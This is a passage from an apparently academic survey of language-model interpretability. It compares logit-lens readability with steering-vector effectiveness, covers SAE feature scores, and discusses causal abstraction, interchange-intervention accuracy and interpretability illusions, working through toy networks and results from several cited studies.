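More importantly, researchers used every decoder in this ladder to look for the answer in an unsteered state, and never to look for the instruction in the vector. In the toy network, this would be like reading the output slot before changing the gate. A researcher could instead train a classifier to identify the task from activations on prompts with worked examples, then apply it to activations on a bare prompt after adding the function vector. If the classifier identified the right task, the vector would have readable content of the directive kind, even though the logit lens decoded it as nonsense.

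### When readability predicts steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports an apparently opposite result, that the concepts the logit lens reads well are the ones that steer well.

Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", and measured how often the lens's top token was the correct answer. The steering vector was the average activation for prompts with one answer minus the average for prompts with the other. Its effect was the increase in the probability of the target answer. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model:

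| Answers | Best lens accuracy | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| hot / cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Across 24 sets of prompts, the rank correlation ρ between lens accuracy and steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored nearly zero on both measures. When Billa kept only concepts with lens accuracy above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or above in the other three models. The correlation also depended on carefully matching the prompts. An earlier comparison of concepts that differed in format and number of answers gave only 0.18.

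The explanation is that decoding is approximately linear. If C(h) stands for the token scores that the lens gives an activation h, then adding a vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

If C(d) gives the target word a high score, adding the vector should make that word more likely. Adding the even/odd vector hardly helped because the target word ranked below 13,000th in the vector's own scores, in a vocabulary of about 256,000, even though the lens could identify many of the right answers.

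Trained probes were much worse predictors of where steering would work. On five broader groups of concepts, such as arithmetic and geography, a linear probe could identify the target with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering worked only near the end, where the lens could also read the answers. Separately, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 13 of 26 didn't change the text, but steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

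Billa suggests, as a rule of thumb, that this type of steering will have a negligible effect if the lens's accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer. For capitals in base Llama, the lens's accuracy is very close to this limit even with ten guesses per prompt, yet function vectors reached a mean accuracy of 0.665.

### Adding an answer or an instruction

The two studies used different kinds of vector. Billa's prompts included "The opposite of hot is", so they covered a task that has a function vector. But Billa computed the steering vector for this group by comparing prompts whose answer was "thin" with all the others, so it pushed the model towards "thin" whatever the question was. The opposites vector that Todd and colleagues built makes the model give a different answer for each word.

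An answer vector can be added late because the output layer only has to turn it into a word, but an instruction vector must be added early enough for the remaining layers to carry it out. The results fit this distinction well. Billa's factual vectors had no effect in the early and middle layers, while Todd and colleagues' vectors stopped working in the late ones. In Nadaf's study, the best layers for adding the capitals vectors to tuned Llama averaged 5.2, but the lens couldn't decode capitals until layer 30. The median gap across all tasks and models that allowed a comparison was 12 layers.

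The toy network contains both kinds of vector. Adding to the output slot o raises the result for every input, and this change shows up directly in the lens. The gate g works like an instruction and doesn't show up in the lens, so a rule that predicts steering from the lens works for o but not for g.

The studies partly agree on which tasks are easier to steer. If we rank Nadaf's tasks by lens accuracy and by mean steering accuracy, the correlation between the two rankings is between 0.62 and 0.84 in the six models, not far below Billa's figures. This excludes sentiment, which used a different measure. Models tended to be steered best on the tasks with the most readable answers, though steering also worked well on some tasks with almost no readability.

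This probably reflects what each model can already do. If a model sometimes answers a bare prompt correctly, its answer is likely to be partly readable already, and the model is likely to need only a little steering. Nadaf found correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 between a model's unsteered accuracy on a task and its steering accuracy. The lens may therefore predict steering accuracy in these data even if it decodes nothing from the vector.

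Billa's experiment on refusal is harder to fit into either group. Subtracting a refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct worked from the middle layers onwards. Refusal isn't a single word that the lens can score, so Billa tried to predict the best layer by measuring how well the direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This separation had a correlation of 0.945 with steering. It predicted little for factual answers, so the best predictor evidently depends on what the vector is meant to change.

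The failure of Nadaf's tuned lens is weak evidence about tuned lenses in general. Nadaf trained the simpler version on about 8,000 activations per layer, and it often made readings slightly worse. Billa's tuned lens, trained on 100 million tokens, could read 69.8% of geography answers at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 26.0% for the plain lens. But even Billa's did not make factual answers readable in the earliest layers, and the plain lens was usually better for choosing where to steer.

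### Features for reading and features for steering

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to compare reading with control. An SAE feature's label describes when the feature is active, which may not match the effect of amplifying it to steer the model.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. They first applied the logit lens to the feature's direction and kept the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list:

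output score = [(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, after amplification] − [the same, before]

Two features in Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One, at layer 8, was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.822, but its output score was nearly zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". The other, at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its top tokens were forms of "hair", and amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair.

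Among 6,800 features from two Gemma models, high input scores occurred mostly in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Few features scored highly on both. Those that did often promoted a word that goes with the feature's main token instead of the token itself. For example, amplifying a "contact" feature produced text about "lenses".

Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, which scores steered text from 0 to 2, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier SAE results. Part of that improvement came from rerunning the evaluation, which gave higher scores even without selection. In their own runs, the strictest selection raised the score from 0.293 with unselected features to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07.

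The output score is partly a test of readability. A feature scores high when amplifying it promotes the tokens that the lens predicts. A feature that makes the model do a task would probably score low, because its lens tokens wouldn't be the answers. Features in the middle layers tended to score poorly on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. A function vector also plays that kind of role.

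A comparison of whole SAEs also found only a weak link between label quality and steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured how well a language model could predict each SAE's activations from its labels, and how well the SAE's features steered on AxBench. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

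The association was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and slightly negative for some of the denser ones, though these estimates are rough because each group had only 15 SAEs. Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved, but the association with label scores fell to about zero. This result is based on averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't rule out a link between a particular feature's label and its effect. The label scores are also a limited measure of content, since random networks can do almost as well on them.

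### Decomposing a steering vector

Researchers can try to interpret a steering vector by splitting it into SAE features that already have labels. Passing the vector through the SAE and listing the features that become active can give the wrong answer even if all the labels are right, because SAEs learn from whole activations and a steering vector is a difference between activations.

An SAE typically computes a feature's coefficient in three steps: it measures the activation along a learned direction, adds a learned offset and turns negative results into zero. Suppose there are two features with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and the offset is −1 for both:

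| | Measured along d₁ and d₂ | SAE coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Average with the behaviour | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Average without it | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Difference between the averages | 2, −3 | 1, 0 |

The steering vector 2d₁ − 3d₂ strengthens the first feature and weakens the second even more, but the SAE's output includes only a small amount of the first. The −3d₂ term, which accounts for 69% of the vector's squared length, disappears because the SAE's coefficients can't be negative. The offset also halves the first feature's coefficient. This offset would cancel out in a comparison of two activations, but it doesn't when the SAE processes their difference.

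In this example, the researcher can avoid both problems by encoding the two sets of activations separately and subtracting their coefficients, which gives (3 − 1, 1 − 4), or (2, −3). With real data, it would be best to encode each activation before averaging. The method requires the prompts that produced the vector, so it can't be used on a vector found by numerical search. It also misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could include the part responsible for steering.

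A decomposition therefore needs its own causal test. If the labelled features explain the vector, adding their weighted sum should have about the same effect as adding the original vector. If the effect remains only when the unexplained remainder is included, the labelled features leave out something important.

### The best direction for each job

The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

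The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is c + n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise, and the second entry is n. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives c exactly, so the best probe points along (1, −1). Changing c from 0 to 1 changes only the first entry, so the difference between the average activations for those two values points along (1, 0). If later layers respond only to the first entry, adding a unit vector along (1, −1) has about 71% of the effect of adding one along (1, 0), because part of the vector lies along the second entry.

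Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions with large unrelated variation, as the best probe does in the example. As λ grows, w approaches Δμ, the usual steering vector. Like Luo and colleagues, they matched the vectors on how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

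In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that read the concept best was further from Δμ than the one that steered best. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. On truthfulness, directions near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

The size of the difference varied by concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. Much of that advantage came from using different texts to build the vectors and to test steering. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

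Δμ still carried information about both concepts, and the best probes had some steering effect, so this result is less extreme than finding a vector that steers but can't be read. But researchers can't assume that the most accurate probe gives the direction along which the model's behaviour is easiest to change. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from a formula, so probes trained in the ordinary way may behave somewhat differently.

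They also built a vector for "unknown" by comparing factual questions the model could answer correctly with those it couldn't. Adding it made the models say they didn't know more often. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers they repeated almost every time. A random direction also affected the inconsistent answers more in all three models, though by much less, so part of the difference may be because any disturbance can easily change an uncertain answer.

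The "unknown" vector mainly captured the difference between declining to answer and answering correctly, which is narrower than the missing knowledge its name implies. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the training questions in the "no correct answer" group. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a vector built from wrong answers alone.

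## Causal abstraction as a test of a stated algorithm

Researchers can easily give a steering vector too broad a name, as with the "unknown" vector, because they don't have to say in advance exactly what the named state should do. Causal abstraction requires them to specify this by writing down an algorithm whose variables have stated meanings and choosing which part of the network stands for each variable. They then change a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network. If they have located the variable correctly, the network's answer should change in the same way as the algorithm's.

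### Two routes to one result

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as an equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. Run(L_i) lists the values of every part of the network after the intervention. τ translates this list into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both methods give the same result for every intervention in an agreed set.

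Their example comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, B₂ is defined the same way for the last two, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

The network that implements it has four inputs, two layers of four ReLU units and one output. The first layer computes

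h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, so their sum is the distance p between the first two inputs. Likewise, h₃ + h₄ is the distance q between the last two. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output layer gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

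An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If p and q are both 0, the output is 0. If only one is 0, the output is 1% of the other, so the answer is "no". If both are positive, the subtracted term is normally larger and the output is 0.

No single unit stands for B₁. The researcher instead matches B₁ to the pair h₁ and h₂, reading it as 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ, and matches B₂ to h₃ and h₄. This assignment is the alignment map. To test it, take a base run on the inputs 3, 3, 5, 2 and a source run on 4, 1, 2, 2, and copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base:

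| Run | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Base | h = (0, 0, 3, 0), output 0.03, "no" | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, "no" |
| Source | h = (3, 0, 0, 0), output 0.03, "no" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, "no" |
| Base with B₁ from the source | h = (3, 0, 3, 0), output 0, "yes" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, "yes" |

Both original runs output "no", so the "yes" can't have come from copying the source's answer, as it could with whole-state patching. A wrong alignment map would quickly fail this test. If the researcher had matched B₁ to h₁ alone, copying h₁ = 0 from a source run on 1, 4, 2, 2 would leave the answer at "no", although the algorithm predicts "yes".

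### Scoring the match

In practice nobody can test every intervention, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesized algorithm predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements that algorithm.

An IIA score needs a baseline. If half the swaps should change a yes-or-no answer, swaps that do nothing score 50%. IIA is also an average, so it doesn't show where the algorithm fails. The equality network goes wrong when one distance is more than 199 times the other. With distances p = 0.01 and q = 3, it outputs about 0.01, which means "no", though both pairs are mismatched. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) is meant to find the inputs where an algorithm fails. It links two inputs if swaps between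 them work in both directions, then groups the linked inputs. This separates the inputs the algorithm explains from the ones it doesn't.

Interchange interventions also use only values that some input produces, so a perfect IIA for the toy network's gate would not show what steering the gate to 0.5 does.

### Searching for the variables

Someone who designs a network knows which units to swap. Training usually spreads a variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Suppose two neurons hold a variable b and an unrelated quantity n in this form:

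h = b × (0.6, 0.8) + n × (−0.8, 0.6)

A base run with b = 0 and n = 5 gives the activation (−4, 3), and a source run with b = 5 and n = 0 gives (3, 4). Copying only the first neuron from the source run into the base run produces (3, 3), which changes b to 4.2 but also lowers n to −0.6. To change b alone, the researcher has to measure both activations along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), replace the base run's first coordinate with the source run's, and convert back. This gives (−1, 7), where b is 5 and n is still 5.

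Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to use. It starts from a random rotation R of the activation space and performs the swap

h′ = R⁻¹(first k entries of Rh from the source, remaining entries of Rh from the base)

Gradient descent then adjusts R so that the network's answers after the swap agree more often with the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which a search over groups of neurons failed to find the equality algorithm, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal it.

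The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a variant of DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, in two versions of a language model from different stages of training. The best swaps produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. Accuracy was just as poor on the problems used to choose the swaps, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the result. The carry might be somewhere else, or the models might add without one.

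### Content from a causal role

Causal abstraction also offers an account of what a state represents. A child might solve the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the algorithm above, some state in the child's brain plays the role of B₂, and Geiger and colleagues hold that this role lets us say the state represents the two faces as having the same expression. The state meets Harding's three criteria, including misrepresentation, since setting it to "different" when both faces are smiling leads to the wrong answer. In the network, h₃ and h₄ together inherit the same content.

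A direction's place in an algorithm can determine its content even when the logit lens can't read the direction, as with the toy network's gate. A researcher could test a function vector this way by stating an algorithm with a variable for the current task and swapping that variable's value between prompts.

However, the content depends on which alignment maps are allowed. For example, a second circuit for the equality task might have one part, D₁, that records whether the first two inputs match, and another, D₂, that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. Nothing in this circuit seems to track whether the last two inputs match. But if we define B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ always has the right value, and the circuit perfectly matches the original algorithm.

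But the interventions become odd, because setting B₁ to 0 without disturbing B₂ requires fixing D₁ at 0 and also rewiring D₂ to compute whether the last two inputs differ. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm.

### Any algorithm in any network

With no limit on the alignment map, the problem becomes much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

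- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- The network is injective, so that different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- It is surjective in the sense that, from every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- It has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
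- It solves the task.

These assumptions are mostly reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, a transformer with random initial weights is injective with probability 1. Surjectivity can fail in principle, but studies suggest that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

The proof constructs a map that encodes the whole input in each coordinate of a layer. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers aren't, so every input can have its own number. Any one coordinate is then enough to look up the value of every variable in the algorithm.

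Suppose input P has the code (1, 1) and input Q has (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from Q's run into P's gives (2, 1), which no input produces, so the map can assign any unused activation to it. If the algorithm predicts "yes" for this swap, the map can use an activation that makes the rest of the network answer "yes". Surjectivity guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are enough of them to give every mixed code its own, which keeps the map invertible. Doing this for every swap, layer by layer, makes the network agree with the algorithm every time.

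Such a swap succeeds even though the network computes nothing with the variable, because the map determines both the variable's value and the answer that follows from it. The theorem shows only that the map exists. Nobody would write one out for a real model, since even a single variable and a thousand inputs would require 999,000 entries, one for each mixture.

### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether training could find maps that do something similar. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can transform the activation space nonlinearly. One test used the task from Wang and colleagues' circuit study, in which a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. The proposed algorithm has a single variable for whether the first or the second person is the giver.

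In Pythia language models with random weights, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% for all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps also worked well on the two smallest models after training, even though these models had never learned the task. The search for a map failed in one of five trained versions of the largest model, perhaps because of how the researchers trained the map.

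The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. They can still get a perfect IIA because the score counts only runs that include a swap, so the network's failures without a swap don't lower it. A random network preserves the names and their order in some form, so a flexible map can extract them and choose an activation that leads to the right name.

On the equality task, the most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy in small random networks. But one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first input and does all the comparisons later, scored only about 50% with every type of map. Its map seems to have been too complicated to learn in full. When Sutter and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, the map fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy, though that isn't evidence that it would work on new ones.

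### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers had a similar argument about computation much earlier. According to Shagrir, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every physical system meeting minimal conditions implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20.1 to 20.2 to 20.3 degrees while an automaton goes through the states A, B, A. If we call 20.1 and 20.3 degrees "A" and 20.2 degrees "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence. John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him.

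Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His account requires the system to have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the automaton's state, with causal relations among them that match the automaton's rules, including the rules for states the system never enters. The rock fails because its temperature does not determine what it would have done if the automaton had started in B. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes this appeal to what would have happened. That dispute matters less for neural networks, because researchers can produce the alternative states and observe what the network does.

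Sutter and colleagues' result is stronger than Putnam's in that its maps give the right answer under every permitted swap, so requiring separate parts and correct counterfactuals doesn't exclude them. But it is weaker in scope, because it applies only to networks that already do the task and so doesn't cover a rock, as Putnam's does. It also leaves open how the network does the task.

Geiger and colleagues see the proof as positive because it gives a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm, where each variable can be changed while leaving the others alone. On an interventionist view, such control is a mark of good explanation. They are inclined to accept abstraction under an unrestricted map as sufficient for implementing an algorithm. But a researcher who accepts this can't use a perfect IIA to decide between two algorithms for the same task, since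 both would pass. The choice has to come from restrictions on the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar point in proofs about when two networks share an interpretation. The proofs don't treat the faithfulness of each interpretation as a separate quantity, because it is built into the set of allowed alignments.

### Allowing only linear maps

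The simplest restriction is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions. Information stored this way is also easy for later layers to use.

The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Let p, q and r each say whether two inputs are equal. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to compute the answer in the first way and another to do it in the second, then looked for both algorithms in each, with these approximate results at the layer that held the variables:

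| Network trained on | Map | IIA for "(p and q) or (q and r)" | IIA for "q and (p or r)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(p and q) or (q and r)" | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| "(p and q) or (q and r)" | Non-linear | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| "q and (p or r)" | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| "q and (p or r)" | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps could not distinguish the algorithms. But the researchers had trained these networks to keep the variables in fixed groups of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. Some small networks store information non-linearly. One type, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, encodes each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. If a language model stored a variable this way, a linear search might miss it. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew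 of no such case in a pretrained language model.

A linear map can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network. Suppose u is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and s makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" have s = −1. A linear map may describe each state by u and s − u, which are −1 and 0 for "the man". Copying u = 1 from "the woman" into this state while keeping s − u at 0 changes s to 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model chooses plural verbs for feminine subjects, though gender never affects verb number when the model runs normally.

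A rotation is safer here, because swapping one rotated coordinate can raise s to at most 0. But if the values of u were −3 and +3, a rotation could raise s to 2. Their proof for rotations therefore needs stricter conditions than their proof for linear maps in general.

They found this behaviour in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, the map let the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama-3.1-8B, it let researchers control the carry in two-digit addition, which rotations alone had failed to do. The carry result is more worrying because people might well believe that the model uses this signal to carry. When the researchers removed the two directions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random pairs of directions. Other components might have compensated, so this isn't conclusive.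 But the same signal could also be made to change sums by amounts other than 10, which nobody thinks the model carries.

Restricting the maps to linear ones restores part of the content standard. It adds an assumption about the vehicle, that the variable lies along directions, but doesn't specify what the variable represents. In the gender example, the direction for u does carry information about gender, but the model doesn't use this information to choose the verb, and the map supplies that link.

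### Putting a price on complexity

A more flexible approach would allow any map but prefer simple ones. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this by following the largest Pythia model through training. The model began to learn the naming task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout, even at step 0, but maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to find, and the simplest map that works is more informative than the highest IIA.

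Deciding how much weight to give simplicity is harder. Suppose one algorithm gets 90% with a linear map and another gets 98% with a four-layer map. If we subtract one percentage point for each of the four layers, the second algorithm scores higher, 94 to 90, but if we subtract three, it scores lower, 86 to 90. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set this penalty, and they point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes. Hewitt and Liang's control task was one partial solution for probes, and a comparison with random networks could serve the same purpose here.

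An answer to Putnam's rock suggests a rough upper limit on the power of an alignment map. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* observes that one could "implement" any program by matching its steps to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but that this mapping only lists the steps. By the same reasoning, an alignment map is too powerful if it could perform the task itself from the information in the activation. This limit excludes the answer key in the proof. It helps less with simple algorithms, because even a modest map could compute which of two people is the giver.

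Penalising complexity favours variables in an easily decoded format, which is close to what Baker and colleagues call usability. This requirement is weaker than the content standard, because the combination of gender and verb number was simple enough to pass but corresponded to no concept that the model used.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues propose judging an alignment by what it predicts. People usually want an explanation of a skill, and a skill extends beyond the tested examples. If the child uses the equality algorithm, the child should still succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the state we called "same" represented at most "same expression".

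Testing the map on unseen names separates trained from random networks better than a high IIA does. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested only on new names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random model had probably learned how particular names appear in its activations, while the trained model handled new names the same way as old ones.

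Testing swaps on new inputs won't always expose a false algorithm. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues also evaluated their maps on examples held out from training. But a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects will usually do so for new nouns too, so the false link to the verb will carry over. That link is easier to expose if the algorithm also has to predict what the model does without a swap. The gender algorithm predicts "the woman next to the counter are", which a model competent at English won't write.

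The carry also passes this check, because every correct method of addition gives the same sums. The model's mistakes would be more informative. If a model answers 81 for 27 + 64, the proposed carry variable explains the error if its value on that problem is "no carry", but if its value is "carry", something else produced the answer. Geiger and colleagues cite similar work, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question, such as one that asked whether a price lay within a range but gave the price in Turkish lira.

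Of these repairs, the appeal to prediction does most to restore the content standard, because a researcher has to say what the variable represents to decide which new cases count. For example, a variable for whether two things are the same should also work on arrows, while one for whether two faces have the same expression need not. But the content doesn't have to be visible to a decoder. Suppose a researcher learns a "current task" subspace by swapping between prompts about capitals and prompts about opposites. If swapping the same subspace also transfers the tasks of forming plurals and past tenses, which weren't used in the search, that supports the proposed content even if the logit lens finds only fragments of words there.

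## Interventions that succeed through pathways the network does not use

Swapping a learned subspace can transfer a task from one prompt to another even if the model does not use that subspace to keep track of the task. Using a plain rotation as the alignment map and getting the same result on new prompts do not rule this out. The swap may combine parts of two activations in a way that no input does, and so affect the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

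### A swap that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call it an interpretability illusion when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the network does not use. A state of two numbers, (d, m), can illustrate this. Inputs change d but always leave m at 0, and the output layer reads only m. This makes d causally disconnected, because nothing later reads it, and m dormant, because changing it would change the output but no input does so.

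Suppose d is −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run. To swap along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, a researcher measures both states along v and adds the difference to the base state:

new state = (−1, 0) + [1/√2 − (−1/√2)] × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Swapping along v changes the output from 0 to 1. But copying the whole source state gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Swapping d alone or m alone also leaves the output at 0. The swap along v works because d differs between the two runs, and the swap turns half of that difference into a change in m.

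Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task from Wang and colleagues' circuit study, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction to swap, nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the two names. In these results, a reduction of 100% means that the swap removed the model's average preference for the right name, and a negative number means that it strengthened the preference:

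| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

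The MLP's 3,072 hidden activations pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and activity there can't affect anything later. Most of the learned MLP direction's effect depended on its component in that null space. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without the component that the name-copying heads can't read. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's computation.

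Makelov and colleagues expect such illusory directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. The MLP reads the residual stream that carries the signal, so its hidden activations will usually vary with the signal, including in the null space of its output matrix. The output matrix can also write almost any signal, given the right change in the hidden activations. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was stronger.

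Pathways the network does not normally use may also explain why researchers can edit a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in layers that don't seem to store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a common editing method was nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that is causally disconnected from the model's output, the edit almost entirely stopped working.

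### Latent structure or illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as discoveries about distributed representations. The two-number example illustrates their view if we let p = d + m and q = d − m, so that the output m equals (p − q)/2. On every natural input, p and q both equal d, and the network can be described as holding two copies of d that cancel. In these terms, swapping along v changes only p, setting it to 1. Since q stays at −1, the output is 1, as the formula predicts.

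The two descriptions give the same result for every possible intervention, so no experiment on this network can distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues thought the cancelling description unlikely for real models because it would require pairs of strong signals to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another, including MLPs with random weights. That is a good argument, but it depends on treating an MLP as a meaningful unit. They acknowledge that calling the direction illusory becomes much harder to defend if researchers may freely mix activations from different components.

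Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes the disconnected part. They use a three-unit network from the original paper, in which an input x produces the state (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit plainly carries the signal, and swapping its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the null-space part of the third unit's direction, the same swap raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

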